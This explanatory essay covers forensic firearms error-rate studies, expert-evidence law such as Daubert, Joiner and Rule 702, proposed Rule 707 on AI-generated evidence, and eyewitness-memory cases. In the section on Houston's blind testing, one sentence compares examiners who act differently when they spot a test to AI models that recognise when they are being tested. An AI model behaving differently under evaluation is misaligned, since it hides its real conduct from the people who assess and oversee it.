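Examiners object to counting any inconclusive answer as an error. Monson, Smith and Peters (2022), in *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*, argue that an inconclusive answer makes no claim about where a bullet came from and so cannot be false. A bullet may be too damaged to compare, or a gun may leave poor marks, and an examiner who guessed in such cases would make more mistakes. Neuman, Hundl and colleagues (2022), in *Blind testing in firearms*, compare an inconclusive answer to the detection limit of a chemical test.

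This argument is persuasive for poorly marked items, but they explain few of the 735 inconclusive answers. The participants judged only 2.3% of the known cartridge cases to be unsuitable for comparison. They also answered "inconclusive" to 1% of same-gun sets and 34% of different-gun sets, although the cartridge cases in both came from the same pistols and ammunition.

Laboratory rules probably explain more of the inconclusive answers than the difficulty of the sets does. Some laboratories do not let examiners eliminate a gun of the right design even if its fine marks differ, so the closest answer they can give is "inconclusive". In Baldwin and colleagues' study, 96 examiners never gave that answer for a different-gun set, while 45 gave it for all ten. Those 45 examiners accounted for 450 of the 735 inconclusive answers, and it seems unlikely that each of them received ten unusually difficult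 sets.

An inconclusive result can also be evidence in the defendant's favour. In *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons*, Guyll and colleagues (2023) tested 228 examiners on pairs of cartridge cases fired from the same gun or from different guns. The examiners' definite answers were more than 99% correct for both kinds of pair. With inconclusives included, examiners identified 93.4% of same-gun pairs but eliminated only 63.5% of different-gun pairs. They answered "inconclusive" for about 6% of same-gun pairs and 36% of different-gun pairs. If the two kinds of pair are equally common, about 86% of inconclusives come from different guns. If nine pairs in ten come from the same gun, about 40% of inconclusives come from different guns, which is still four times the 10% share of different-gun pairs overall.

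### The FBI-Ames study

Monson and colleagues at the FBI Laboratory reported a larger study that the FBI ran with Ames Laboratory, where Baldwin's team worked. In it, 173 volunteers made 8,640 comparisons of bullets and cartridge cases. *Accuracy, Repeatability, and Reproducibility of Firearm Comparisons* (Chumbley, Morris and colleagues, 2021), an earlier account of the study, covers another 11,490 comparisons, which tested whether examiners repeated their own answers and agreed with one another.

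The researchers made the accuracy test difficult on purpose. They used steel cartridge cases, which take marks less well than brass, and guns made one after another, which may share marks from the factory. The table applies the three methods to the different-gun comparisons in both studies.

| Study and items | False identifications | Inconclusives | Eliminations | Inconclusives not errors | Inconclusives dropped | Inconclusives as errors |
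|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baldwin, cartridge cases | 22 | 735 | 1,421 | 1.0% | 1.5% | 35% |
| FBI-Ames, cartridge cases | 26 | 1,434 | 1,375 | 0.9% | 1.9% | 51% |
| FBI-Ames, bullets | 20 | 1,861 | 961 | 0.7% | 2.0% | 66% |

The bullet examiners have the lowest error rate by the first method and the highest by the other two. The first rate is low because they gave fewer definite answers and so had fewer chances to be wrong. Their answers were no better than those for cartridge cases.

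An analysis can also count only some inconclusives as errors. The profession's scale has three grades of inconclusive, the first of which means that the marks agree somewhat but not enough for an identification. Examiners gave this answer for 268 of the different-gun bullet pairs. Counting only those inconclusives as errors would raise the false-positive rate for bullets from 0.7% to 10.1%. Calling that answer an error is harsh on an examiner who declined to declare a match, but a jury that heard "some agreement" might well hold it against the defendant.

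In *Methodological Problems in Every Black-Box Study of Forensic Firearm Comparisons* (2024), the statistician Maria Cuellar and her co-authors examined 28 validation studies and found flaws "so grave that they render the studies invalid", according to Undark's *Rifling Through the Evidence* (2026). Cuellar told Undark that the published error rates could be a few points off or completely misleading, and that nobody knows which. She does not claim that examiners are usually wrong. Alicia Carriquiry, another statistician critical of the studies, agrees that the error rates are unknown but says that firearms examination is not junk science.

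### Who takes part, and what they examine

Khan and Carriquiry found that existing black-box studies rely on volunteers and do not account for high rates of missing answers. In data from a fingerprint study, they found that ignoring the missing answers probably makes error rates look too low.

A few examiners who enroll but return nothing could change a study's error rate considerably. In Baldwin and colleagues' study, 66 of the 284 people who enrolled returned nothing. If five of them had been as error-prone as the worst five participants, and the other 61 had made no false identifications, the number of false identifications would have risen from 22 to 42 and the rate from 1.0% to 1.5%.

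Monson and colleagues correctly reply that there is no empirical basis for assuming that volunteers are better than other examiners, but there is also none for assuming that they are typical. They also compared participants who did fewer comparisons with those who did more, and reported no significant difference in accuracy (*p* = 0.309). The published counts yield that value in a test of whether the mix of false positives and false negatives differed between the groups (0 and 6 in one, 10 and 27 in the other). This is not a test of whether one group made errors more often. It also provides no information about the 83 people who expressed interest in the study but never took part.

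The materials also differ from those in casework. Baldwin and colleagues collected clean cartridge cases from new guns and let examiners compare cases fired close together in sequence. Monson and colleagues suggest that their error rates are an upper bound for casework because their items were harder. But they also list corrosion, debris and impact damage, all of which occur at crime scenes, among the things that spoil marks. Damaged bullets might mainly produce more inconclusive results, or they might produce more false matches, and a sample of undamaged bullets cannot show which.

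NIST, the American standards institute, has recommended that analysts report how their method performed on the samples most similar to the evidence in the case. This would address the problem directly if somebody has tested the method on enough bullets in similar condition.

The studies may overstate error rates in practice, because both asked examiners to work alone, whereas many laboratories have a second examiner check each comparison. But the second examiner often knows the first one's answer. Scientific American described a Rhode Island case in which reviewers who knew that a colleague had declared a match overlooked basic differences between the items. One examiner looked at the items twice and missed the differences both times.

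### Test items hidden in casework

Participants in black-box studies know they are being tested. In a *blind* test, the laboratory slips mock evidence into ordinary casework so that examiners treat it like any other case. Monson and colleagues say they could not run a blind test, partly because research rules required informed consent. They assume the effects of being watched roughly cancel out, because examiners might take more care in a study but also lack the usual second check and know that their answers won't send anyone to prison.

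The Houston Forensic Science Center began blind tests of its firearms examiners in December 2015. Its quality division imitates police packaging and paperwork, and makes the mock evidence by firing guns, including some the police plan to destroy. Neuman and colleagues report that in the first 51 cases, 11 examiners made no false identifications in 143 different-gun comparisons and no false eliminations in 386 same-gun comparisons. Two examiners had to agree on every conclusion, so the program tested the laboratory's process rather than individuals working alone.

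These results are encouraging but do not rule out the error rates found in other studies. If the true false-positive rate were 1% and the comparisons were independent, a laboratory would see no errors in 143 comparisons about one time in four. The examiners also gave definite answers in only 37 of the 143 comparisons.

The blind results give some support to the claim that examiners who are cautious in studies are also cautious at work. The table shows how often examiners answered "inconclusive" when they knew they were being tested and when the laboratory had tried to hide the test from them.

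| Comparison | FBI-Ames, known test | Houston, hidden test |
|---|---|---|
| Bullets, different guns | 65% | 82% |
| Cartridge cases, different guns | 51% | 66% |
| Bullets, same gun | 20% | 57% |
| Cartridge cases, same gun | 24% | 5% |

The Houston examiners were more cautious in three of the four rows. But their laboratory had deliberately included difficult items, and Neuman and colleagues caution that its inconclusive rate may not match the rate in real cases. Examiners eliminated only 13 of the 72 pairs of bullets fired from different guns, and always because the guns' basic design features differed. Bullet comparisons like these would not have cleared an innocent person whose gun was of the same design as the murder weapon.

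Neuman and colleagues describe the examiners as truly blind, but according to Undark, a later analysis found that three of the 11 had recognised mock items. The laboratory had encouraged examiners to look for tests, offering a gift card for spotting one and charging a one-dollar fine for wrongly suspecting a real case. One examiner noticed that a supposedly recent gun smelled too old.

In a 2025 analysis, Nicholas Scurich and colleagues, including the head of the Houston laboratory, Peter Stout, reported that examiners who realised they had a test item were 43.5% more likely to answer "inconclusive". The cognitive neuroscientist Itiel Dror wrote that the finding "refutes the validity of the entire enterprise" of black-box studies as conducted so far. If examiners avoid difficult decisions only when they know they are being tested, the published error rates leave out the decisions they are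 most likely to get wrong. AI developers have the same worry about models that recognise when they are being tested.

Dror's conclusion goes beyond the evidence. Examiners recognised some items as tests because something about them was odd, and odd items may also be harder to compare. The programme did not randomise which examiners knew that an item was a test. Stout himself notes that the programme was for quality control, that few examiners took part and that the results may not apply to the roughly 900 examiners he estimates work in the United States. Max Guyll and the forensic scientist Todd Weller also dispute the findings. Undark reported in March 2026 that the journal had opened an investigation after receiving concerns about the paper.

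Scurich and colleagues also cite a survey in which examiners said about 20% of their casework comparisons were inconclusive, compared with more than 50% in some studies. Some of that gap could come from the mix of same-gun and different-gun pairs. In the FBI-Ames study, two-thirds of the pairs came from different guns, and examiners answered "inconclusive" to 46% of all pairs. Reweighting the results to a caseload in which nine pairs in ten come from the same gun lowers the inconclusive rate to about 26%, without any change in how examiners behave.

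### *Abruquah v. State*

The Supreme Court of Maryland considered what these studies can support in *Abruquah v. State* (2023). At Kobina Abruquah's trial for murdering his roommate, a firearms examiner told the jury, without qualification, that bullets from the scene had come from a gun Abruquah acknowledged was his. The jury convicted him of first-degree murder and a handgun offence. On appeal he cited reports, studies and testimony that questioned the reliability of firearms identification.

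The court ruled for him by four votes to three on June 20, 2023. Chief Justice Matthew Fader wrote for the majority that the evidence before the trial court could support a reliable conclusion that marks on bullets were consistent or inconsistent with those from a particular gun, but did not show that the method could "reliably support an unqualified conclusion" that the bullets came from that gun. The examiner should not have given that opinion. The majority also found the error was not harmless, so it reversed the conviction and ordered a new trial.

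The court rejected the inference from a method's good performance in studies to an unqualified statement about particular bullets. This inference is described as an analytical gap in the later section on legal tests. The court did not reject firearms examination itself.

Justices Hotten, Gould and Eaves dissented. The examiners' professional association, AFTE, sided with them. It said that the court had overlooked foundations of the discipline and had been vague about what counts as "unqualified" testimony. Citing Gould's dissent, it also complained that the majority had minimised the role of jurors. On the view that jurors should decide, a defence lawyer can expose the studies' weaknesses in cross-examination and the jury can weigh them.

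Research on mock jurors gives some reason to doubt that this works. Garrett, Scurich and Crozier (2020), in *Mock Jurors’ Evaluation of Firearm Examiner Testimony*, found that cross-examination did not appear to affect verdicts. But their results also cast doubt on the majority's approach, because most attempts to soften an examiner's wording made no difference either. Only the most limited statement, that the examiner "cannot exclude the defendant's gun", reduced guilty verdicts. Garrett, Scurich and Faigman (2025) later studied the wording that the Maryland court had approved and found it ineffective, as their title indicates, in *Ineffectiveness of the “Consistent with” Judicial Limitation on Forensic Firearm Identification Testimony*.

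Maryland courts have since allowed the more limited statement. Mealey's *Maryland Firearms Examiner’s Testimony Is Admissible Under Abruquah, Court Says* (2025) describes an appeal in which judges upheld the admission of testimony that a single unknown gun could not be excluded as the source of evidence from two crime scenes.

In June 2026, Maryland's Supreme Court also narrowed the reach of *Abruquah*, calling it a "case-specific" ruling in *State v. Thornton & Dunbar*, not a ban on unqualified firearms testimony. The court was applying plain-error review, which requires a defendant who did not object at trial to show that the mistake was clear or obvious, and it held that admitting such testimony did not meet that standard. Prosecutors in the state can therefore still offer an unqualified match, but if the defence objects, they need better evidence for it than the trial court had in *Abruquah*.

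## The legal tests for linking a study to a case

An American judge deciding whether a jury may hear an expert asks whether the science is reliable and whether it bears on an issue the parties dispute. Judges call the second requirement *fit*, and even an excellent study can fail it. In *Abruquah*, the problem fell between these requirements, in the step from the firearms studies to the examiner's unqualified opinion. The rules behind that decision come mostly from cases about fraud, a morning sickness drug, an electrician's lung cancer and a burst tyre.

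### *Downing*, *Daubert* and the phases of the moon

The idea of fit entered American law through a dispute over eyewitness research. Prosecutors said John Downing had posed as a "Reverend Claymore" to obtain goods he never paid for. Twelve people who had dealt with Claymore identified Downing, who said they were mistaken. The trial judge refused to let a psychologist testify about the reliability of eyewitnesses.

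In *United States v. Downing* (1985), a federal appeals court held that the trial judge could not automatically exclude expert testimony on eyewitness identification. He had to consider how reliable the research was, whether it might mislead the jury, and whether it fitted the disputed facts. The defence had to explain in detail how the research applied to the identifications in this case. Experiments on weapon focus, for example, would not have helped, because the witnesses had met Claymore through business and no weapon was involved. The trial judge then held a hearing and excluded the psychologist's testimony again.

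The Supreme Court adopted the requirement in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). Two boys were born with malformed limbs after their mothers took Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness. The company's expert reviewed more than 30 published studies of over 130,000 patients, none of which found that the drug caused malformations. The families' eight experts relied on animal and test-tube experiments, the drug's chemical structure and a reanalysis of the human data.

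The Court told judges to examine an expert's methods themselves. They could ask whether anyone had tested the theory, whether other scientists had reviewed it, how often the method gave wrong answers and whether the field accepted it. They also had to check the method's fit with the question in the case, because a method can be valid for one purpose and not another. In the Court's example, an astronomer can use the phases of the moon to help a jury decide whether a certain night was dark. But without good grounds for linking the moon to behaviour, evidence that the moon was full won't help the jury decide whether someone behaved irrationally that night.

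When the case returned to the appeals court in 1995, the judges used fit to set a numerical threshold. The families had to show that Bendectin had more likely than not caused these boys' injuries, so the judges required evidence that it more than doubled the risk. If *RR* is the risk among exposed people divided by the risk among unexposed people, the share of exposed cases that the exposure explains is:

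(*RR* − 1) / *RR*

Suppose a defect occurs in 10 of every 10,000 births without a drug and in 15 of every 10,000 with it. The drug accounts for five of the 15 cases, or one in three. It would account for more than half of the cases only if the relative risk (*RR*) were above 2. A family could not win on the basis of a 50% increase in risk alone, even though a drug with that effect would be seriously harmful.

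The formula turns a group result into a statement about one person by assuming that the two groups are otherwise alike and that the drug did not prevent some defects while causing others. As with weapons and eyewitnesses, the totals cannot show whether the drug did both.

### The mice in *Joiner*

Robert Joiner was an electrician for the city of Thomasville, Georgia. He worked with his hands in the fluid that cooled the city's transformers, and it sometimes splashed into his eyes and mouth. In 1983 the city discovered that some of the fluid contained PCBs, industrial chemicals that Congress had largely banned as hazardous. Doctors diagnosed Joiner with small-cell lung cancer in 1991, when he was 37. He had smoked for about eight years and had a family history of lung cancer, so he claimed only that the PCBs had promoted the disease and brought it on sooner.

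In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), Joiner's experts relied partly on experiments in which infant mice developed tumours after researchers gave them PCBs. The Supreme Court went through the differences between those experiments and Joiner's case.

| | The experiments | Joiner |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Infant mice | An adult man |
| Route | Injection into the abdomen or stomach | Fluid on the skin, sometimes in the eyes and mouth |
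| Dose | Massive and highly concentrated | Fluid that generally contained 0 to 500 parts of PCBs per million |
| Disease | Alveologenic adenomas | Small-cell carcinoma |

No study showed that PCBs caused cancer in adult mice, and one expert admitted that none had shown it in any other species. These differences match the variations in persons, treatments and outcomes that Shadish, Cook and Campbell use to examine external validity.

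The experts also cited four studies of people. Researchers at an Italian factory found more lung cancer deaths than expected among former workers but would not attribute them to PCBs. A similar excess at an Illinois plant was not statistically significant. A Norwegian study found a significant excess but did not mention PCBs. The people in a Japanese study had been exposed to PCBs, but also to other possible carcinogens, including toxic rice oil they had eaten.

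The Court concluded that the trial judge could exclude the experts. A judge does not have to admit an opinion connected to the data only by the expert's own word, and may find that there is "simply too great an analytical gap between the data and the opinion proffered". Under *Daubert*, judges were to assess an expert's methods, not the conclusions. After *Joiner*, they could also consider whether the methods led to the conclusions.

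The case does not bar animal studies or high doses. Toxicologists have a good reason for using high doses. If a normal dose gives cancer to one mouse in 1,000, a group of 50 mice will show no cases about 95% of the time. Researchers therefore raise the dose, and then have to argue that the results apply to lower doses. Joiner's lawyers never made that argument. The Court complained that they had defended animal studies in general instead of explaining how anyone could extrapolate from these ones.

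Justice John Paul Stevens, who dissented in part, defended the experts' approach of weighing all the studies together, which the Environmental Protection Agency also uses to assess risks. His objection to judging each study separately is fair, since several weak studies with different faults can together support a conclusion that none supports alone. But a regulator may restrict a chemical because it might cause cancer, while Joiner had to show that a chemical had probably caused his cancer.

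The Court also held that appeals courts should overturn such rulings only for an abuse of discretion. *Joiner* therefore allowed the judge to exclude the experts but did not require it. Two judges can reach opposite decisions about the same gap and both be upheld.

### A method that works in general

*Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) extended these duties to experts who rely on experience. A tyre blew out on Patrick Carmichael's minivan, and one passenger died. Carmichael's expert inspected the tyre by sight and touch. He theorised that a tyre driven while underinflated shows at least two of four signs, such as extra wear at the edges, and that a tyre showing fewer probably failed because of a defect. He found traces of all four signs and two badly repaired punctures, but judged none of them significant.

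The trial judge excluded the expert's testimony, and the Supreme Court agreed. The justices accepted that an expert may learn about tyres by looking at them. But good results with ordinary tyres would not have been enough, because the question was whether this expert could reliably use that method to decide what had happened to this tyre, which was old, worn and repaired. He could not even say whether it had travelled more than 10,000 miles, or more than 50,000.

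### Rule 702

Federal Rule of Evidence 702 now contains most of this law. The side that offers a qualified expert must show the judge that four things are more likely than not:

1. The expert's knowledge will help the jury understand the evidence or decide a disputed fact.
2. The testimony rests on sufficient facts or data.
3. The testimony comes from reliable principles and methods.
4. The opinion reflects a reliable application of those principles and methods to the facts of the case.

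Fit belongs mainly to the first condition. The analytical gap may appear under the second or the fourth.

An amendment in December 2023 added the words "more likely than not" to Rule 702, but the Supreme Court had already set that standard for admissibility in general in 1987. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, explains that many courts had nevertheless been treating the rule's conditions as questions of *weight*, meaning how much the jury should rely on testimony it has already heard. For instance, a judge might admit testimony based on thin data because the defence could ask the expert about the data in cross-examination. Under the amended text, the judge must first decide whether the data are sufficient. The judge must find that the opinion is more likely than not reliable, but need not think it is correct.

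The second change was to the fourth condition. It used to require that the expert had "reliably applied" the method, so an examiner could meet it by following every step and still claim far too much. It now applies to the opinion itself. The drafters were particularly concerned about forensic examiners who claim certainty for a subjective method. The change gives the defence a direct way to object when an examiner goes from a low average error rate to the statement that a bullet came from one gun and no other.

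### How much similarity to demand

If a judge is too strict and insists on an experiment that matches the witness's age, fear, view and delay, no psychologist will be able to testify, because no experiment will reproduce the crime. The jury would then decide without any research, which is hardly safer than deciding with imperfect research. A judge who is too lax leaves jurors to work out whether an experiment with three-second exposures applies to a five-minute robbery. Jurors have less training for that than the expert does, and the mock-juror studies of firearms testimony suggest that cross-examination may not help them much.

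Brian Milward had worked with benzene and developed a rare form of leukaemia. He needed experts to show both that benzene can cause the disease and that it had caused his own case. The disease was too rare to study easily in large groups of people, so his first expert combined several kinds of indirect evidence that benzene can cause it. The trial judge excluded that expert, but an appeals court reversed the decision in 2011, saying that the judge had taken over the jury's job of weighing the evidence. The trial judge then excluded the second expert, who was to show that benzene had caused Milward's own leukaemia, and the appeals court upheld that decision in 2016.

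Critics of the 2011 decision see it as a prime example of the laxity that the amendment was meant to stop. The two rulings look more sensible together, because the case that benzene *can* cause the disease was reasonable, while the case that it *had* caused Milward's was much weaker. Since the amendment, judges have continued to scrutinise claims that a substance caused a particular person's illness. In *Engilis v. Monsanto* (2025), an appeals court upheld the exclusion of an expert who blamed the weedkiller Roundup for a man's lymphoma without reliably ruling out obesity as the cause. The court also said that Rule 702 contains no presumption in favour of admitting experts.

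An expert can avoid the second step by giving *framework testimony*, which describes general findings and leaves the jury to apply them. The committee that drafts the evidence rules endorsed this in its note to the 2000 version of Rule 702, as long as the expert is qualified, the research is reliable and the testimony fits the case. The similarity a judge should demand between the study and the case therefore depends on what the expert plans to say. An expert who says only that confident witnesses can be wrong needs to show very little similarity. An expert who says that a weapon lowers accuracy by 17 points needs studies with exposures and delays like those in the case. Group averages can't show that the weapon caused this witness to make a mistake.

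Framework testimony closes the analytical gap only formally, because jurors must still accept or reject the doubtful inference that the expert no longer makes. An expert who knows that the experiments used short exposures should tell the jurors.

### *Frye*, England and Canada

Before *Daubert*, most American courts followed *Frye v. United States* (1923). James Frye, on trial for murder, wanted to call a psychologist who had measured his blood pressure and concluded that he was telling the truth. The court excluded the testimony because it required a scientific method to have "gained general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs". Several states, including New York and Illinois, still use versions of this test. Maryland stopped using it in 2020, which is why the judges in *Abruquah* asked about analytical gaps.

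Under *Frye*, judges don't have to evaluate the science themselves, but general acceptance is little help in deciding whether a study applies to a particular case. Almost all toxicologists accept that animal experiments are useful, yet the mouse studies Joiner's experts relied on would still have been a poor match for his case. New York's highest court has added a separate check for this problem. In *Cornell v. 360 West 51st Street Realty* (2014), a case about illness and a mouldy apartment, it borrowed the phrase "analytical gap" from *Joiner*.

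English judges have traditionally asked first whether the jury needs an expert at all. In *R v Turner* (1975), a man had killed his girlfriend with a hammer after she told him she had slept with other men and he was not the father of her child. He claimed provocation and wanted a psychiatrist to testify that he was not mentally ill but was likely to react with blind rage. The Court of Appeal ruled the evidence inadmissible because jurors did not need a psychiatrist to tell them how ordinary people react to the strains of life.

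The *Turner* rule saves time when the expert would only repeat common sense. It works badly when common sense is wrong, as it may be about memory. A judge who shares the jury's mistaken beliefs will not notice that anyone needs an expert's help.

In 2011 the Law Commission proposed a statutory test of reliability for expert evidence in England and Wales. The government declined to legislate, but in 2014 the Lord Chief Justice put much of the proposal into the criminal practice directions, which tell judges how to run cases. Judges should consider the quality of the expert's data, how safe it is to draw an inference from them, and whether the method was appropriate for the particular case. These factors are close to the test in *Joiner*, but they guide a decision under case law and don't have the force of a statute.

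In *R v Mohan* (1994), Canada's Supreme Court set out four requirements for expert evidence. The evidence must be relevant, the jury must need it, no other rule may exclude it, and the expert must be properly qualified. Mohan was a paediatrician accused of sexually assaulting four teenage patients. His psychiatrist would have testified that only someone with an abnormal personality could have committed the offences, and that Mohan did not have one. The Court ruled this testimony inadmissible because nobody had shown that such offenders share a sufficiently standard personality profile to compare him with.

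The same court decided a case even closer to the moon example, *R v J.-L.J.* (2000), which concerned a device that measures sexual arousal. Clinicians had used it to monitor the treatment of known offenders. The defence expert wanted to use it to show that the accused was unlikely to have committed the crime, but the Court held that its value in treatment did not establish its value for that purpose. Canadian judges also weigh the benefits of admitting an expert against the drawbacks, such as the risk that the jury will defer too readily. This gives them an explicit ground for excluding sound research that is only loosely connected to the case.

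### Proposed Rule 707 on evidence from AI

Rule 702 applies to witnesses, which leaves a gap when a party offers a machine's conclusion without an expert witness. An expert who uses a facial recognition system to reach an opinion has to defend the system. But Furman notes that the rule does not clearly apply when the witness merely "pressed the button" and does not know how the system works. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) reproduces a starker example from the law professor Jeffrey Bellin, in which no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant did it.

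After meeting in May 2025, the federal Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules recommended a new Rule 707 (*Report to the Standing Committee*, 2025). The version released for public comment that August required "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert to meet the four conditions of Rule 702 if it would count as expert testimony coming from a person. It exempted output from "simple scientific instruments".

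The committee received 59 written comments by the February 2026 deadline. Three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. Many thought "machine-generated" was far too broad, and it was unclear what counted as a simple scientific instrument. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) argued that the text would probably encourage unreliable evidence, the opposite of its purpose. Other critics feared that it would give lawyers a recognised way to offer AI output with no expert to cross-examine. *Evidence Rules Hearing* (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026) includes testimony objecting that judges would have to translate "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses" into terms that suit algorithms.

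People also disagreed about whether the problem existed yet. The Justice Department told the committee that it had not arisen in court and that it would prefer no rule. A federal public defender replied that her colleagues were already seeing such evidence. She objected to AI tools that search a phone's contents for patterns and infer relationships between people, because an expert would normally do that work. She did not object to software that only copies the contents.

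In response, the committee redrafted the rule to cover "artificial intelligence", as defined in a federal statute, and dropped the exemption for instruments. The new version states the four conditions in full and requires advance notice to the other side. The party offering the evidence would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but in "exceptional circumstances" the judge could rely on other proof.

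In the accompanying draft note, the committee asks judges to consider whether anyone has validated the system "in circumstances sufficiently similar to the case at hand". It also asks them to consider whether the training data represent the population involved in the case, and whether people independent of the developer have evaluated the system. These questions apply *Joiner* to software. For example, if a facial recognition system has proved accurate on well-lit passport photographs, a judge would have to decide whether that supports a match from a blurred frame of a security video.

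The note does not define "sufficiently similar", and probably no general definition would work. Its treatment of systems that nobody can explain is a more serious problem. Under the note, judges should usually exclude the output of such systems, but a party may overcome this by using an expert to show how developers trained the system and by producing validation studies with a low error rate. That puts an AI system in much the same position as a firearms examiner whose method is known only by its results. As the disputes over inconclusive answers show, a low error rate can depend heavily on which answers the researchers count and which items they test.

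On May 7, 2026, the committee decided not to release the redraft for another round of comments. It reported this to its parent committee in June for information only, and planned to hear from technical experts and trial lawyers in the autumn. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that the rule was more than three years from taking effect at the earliest. Bellin's abstract describes the proposal as not having survived public comment, which slightly overstates the record, since the committee kept the redraft on its agenda.

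The experts met the committee in Boston on October 15. According to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026), they struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software, so they could not agree on when Rule 707 would apply. The law firm's account mentions no decision on the rule. By November 3, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's work on AI rules, according to Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026). For now, a judge who doubts a machine's conclusion has to exclude it under rules written for other kinds of evidence, or require the party offering it to call an expert.

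## How courts have treated memory experiments and other behavioural research

Before 1983, no American appeals court had overturned a trial judge's decision to exclude an expert on eyewitness memory. Judges said jurors already knew memory was fallible and lawyers could expose a witness's mistakes in cross-examination. They also said an expert would waste time or intrude on the "province of the jury", its job of deciding whom to believe. Most American courts now let the trial judge decide, and many judges admit the testimony.

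### *Chapple* and the dispute of 1983

The Arizona Supreme Court departed from the earlier pattern in *State v. Chapple* (1983). A jury had convicted Dolan Chapple of murder after a brother and sister, Malcolm Scott and Pamela Buck, identified him as a man called Dee. Early in the investigation, Scott said a photograph of someone else resembled Dee. Four months after the crime, he looked at Chapple's photograph and did not pick it. Thirteen months after the crime, he and Buck both picked Chapple's photograph, and both were certain of their identification at trial.

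The defence wanted to call Elizabeth Loftus to testify that people forget fastest at first, that stress makes memory less accurate, and that witnesses who talk to each other can become more certain. She would also have explained that a witness may recognise a face from an earlier set of police photographs and wrongly connect it with the crime. She would not have said whether the eyewitnesses, Scott and Buck, were right. The trial judge excluded her testimony because he thought jurors already knew all this, and the Supreme Court held that this was an error. The court counted the "generality" of her testimony as a reason to admit it, because the jurors could apply it to the facts themselves.

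Scott and Buck had seen Dee for much longer than most witnesses see a culprit, and Loftus admitted that none of her experiments had given people a comparable opportunity. The judges replied that, by implication, the other factors she described could still affect accuracy after a good look. That may be true, but it assumes that her results generalise to witnesses who had a good look, which was the point in doubt. The judges also limited their ruling, saying that trial courts could properly exclude such experts in most cases.

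In the same year, Michael McCloskey and Howard Egeth argued in *American Psychologist* that psychologists had not shown that jurors trust eyewitnesses too much, or that an expert would help jurors tell accurate witnesses from mistaken ones. They thought an expert might simply make jurors distrust all witnesses. Loftus replied in *Silence Is Not Golden* that psychologists already knew enough to be useful and that innocent defendants would suffer if they stayed silent. According to Flowe and colleagues, the two sides also disagreed about external validity. McCloskey and Egeth doubted that laboratory conditions represented those of real witnesses, while Loftus thought the methods and participants varied enough to support general conclusions.

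### What jurors believe and what experts believe

Later surveys support Loftus's view that people hold mistaken beliefs about memory. In a representative telephone survey of the American population, reported in *What People Believe about How Memory Works* (Simons and Chabris, 2011), 63% of respondents agreed that memory works like a video camera, and 37% agreed that the testimony of one confident eyewitness should be enough to convict. However, an expert adds little by telling jurors that darkness makes faces hard to see. According to *Evaluating witness testimony*, lay people often agree with experts about viewing conditions and badly run line-ups, but much less often about other ways in which false memories arise.

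Experts have changed their minds on some questions too. In *Chapple*, Loftus would have testified that a witness's confidence had no relationship to accuracy. Seale-Carlisle, Quigley-McBride and colleagues (2024), in *New insights on expert opinion about eyewitness memory research*, surveyed 76 scientists and compared their answers with surveys from previous decades. Opinion had not changed on most topics. But experts now accept that a witness's first statement of confidence can be informative if the police ran the line-up properly, and they are divided about whether police should show photographs together or one at a time.

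The new view does not support the identifications in *Chapple*, because the witnesses expressed their certainty in court, long after the crime and after seeing many photographs. But an expert who repeated the 1983 testimony today could mislead a jury about a witness who was confident at a fair first line-up.

Experience as an expert witness does not make someone an expert on memory. *An Examination of the Causes and Solutions to Eyewitness Error* describes a Norwegian survey of psychiatrists and psychologists in which the 115 who had testified in that role knew no more about memory than the 819 who had not.

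### The five criteria in *Manson*

In *Manson v. Brathwaite* (1977), the United States Supreme Court set the constitutional test for whether a jury may hear an identification. An undercover officer had bought heroin at an apartment door and, two days later, identified the seller from a single photograph that a colleague had left on his desk. The Court told judges to ask whether the police procedure was unnecessarily suggestive. If it was, they could still admit the identification after weighing five signs of reliability. The National Academies compare these criteria with later research.

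| Criterion in *Manson* | What later research adds |
|---|---|
| The witness's opportunity to view the culprit | Distance, light and other conditions affect accuracy even when the witness has a clear line of sight |
| The witness's degree of attention | A witness can pay close attention to a gun and see little of the face |
| The accuracy of the witness's earlier description | After a brief or poor view of a stranger, people who describe the face well are not much better at recognising it |
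| The witness's certainty | It can be informative at a fair first line-up, but feedback and preparation for trial inflate it |
| The time between the crime and the identification | Memory fades with time, quickly at first |

The National Research Council's *The Legal Framework for Assessment of Eyewitness Identification Evidence* (2014) points out that the Court took these criteria from earlier rulings, not from research. The criteria also have a circular effect, because judges use a witness's certainty to decide whether an identification is reliable despite police suggestion, but suggestion can make a witness more certain. Stronger police influence may therefore make the identification do better on this part of the test. The National Academies note that judges don't have to treat the criteria as independent, so a well-informed judge can avoid much of this problem without waiting for a new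 ruling.

### *Henderson* and its special master

New Jersey's highest court revised the test in *State of New Jersey v. Larry R. Henderson* (2011). The witness, James Womble, had been drinking and smoking crack cocaine on New Year's Eve when two men entered the apartment. One held him at gunpoint in a dark hallway while the other shot his acquaintance. Two weeks later, Womble narrowed eight photographs to two but could not decide between them. The investigating officers came in, promised him protection and told him to "do what you have to do". Womble looked again, slammed his hand on the table and picked Larry Henderson, and he had no doubt about that choice in court eighteen months later.

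The trial judge applied the *Manson* criteria and admitted the identification. He counted it in the identification's favour that Womble had fixed his attention on the man "because he had a gun on him". Research on weapon focus suggests that a visible gun makes an identification less reliable, and Womble testified that he remembered looking at the gun.

The Supreme Court appointed a retired judge, Geoffrey Gaulkin, as special master to examine the science. He heard seven experts, received hundreds of studies and concluded that the research was reliable enough for courts to use with real witnesses. The justices adopted much of his report. On whether laboratory findings generalise, they relied mainly on agreement between different kinds of evidence. They said that laboratory experiments, reviews of police line-ups and DNA exonerations all showed that "the possibility of mistaken identification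 is real".

This kind of agreement is good evidence for that modest claim, because the methods have different weaknesses. It is much weaker evidence that each variable on the court's list has the same effect in real crimes as in the laboratory. For example, the archival studies found no clear effect of a weapon's presence on how often witnesses picked the suspect.

Under the new rules, a defendant who can show some evidence of suggestion gets a hearing at which the judge considers all the relevant variables together, including distance and stress. The court also ordered more detailed jury instructions, which it expected to reduce the need for experts.

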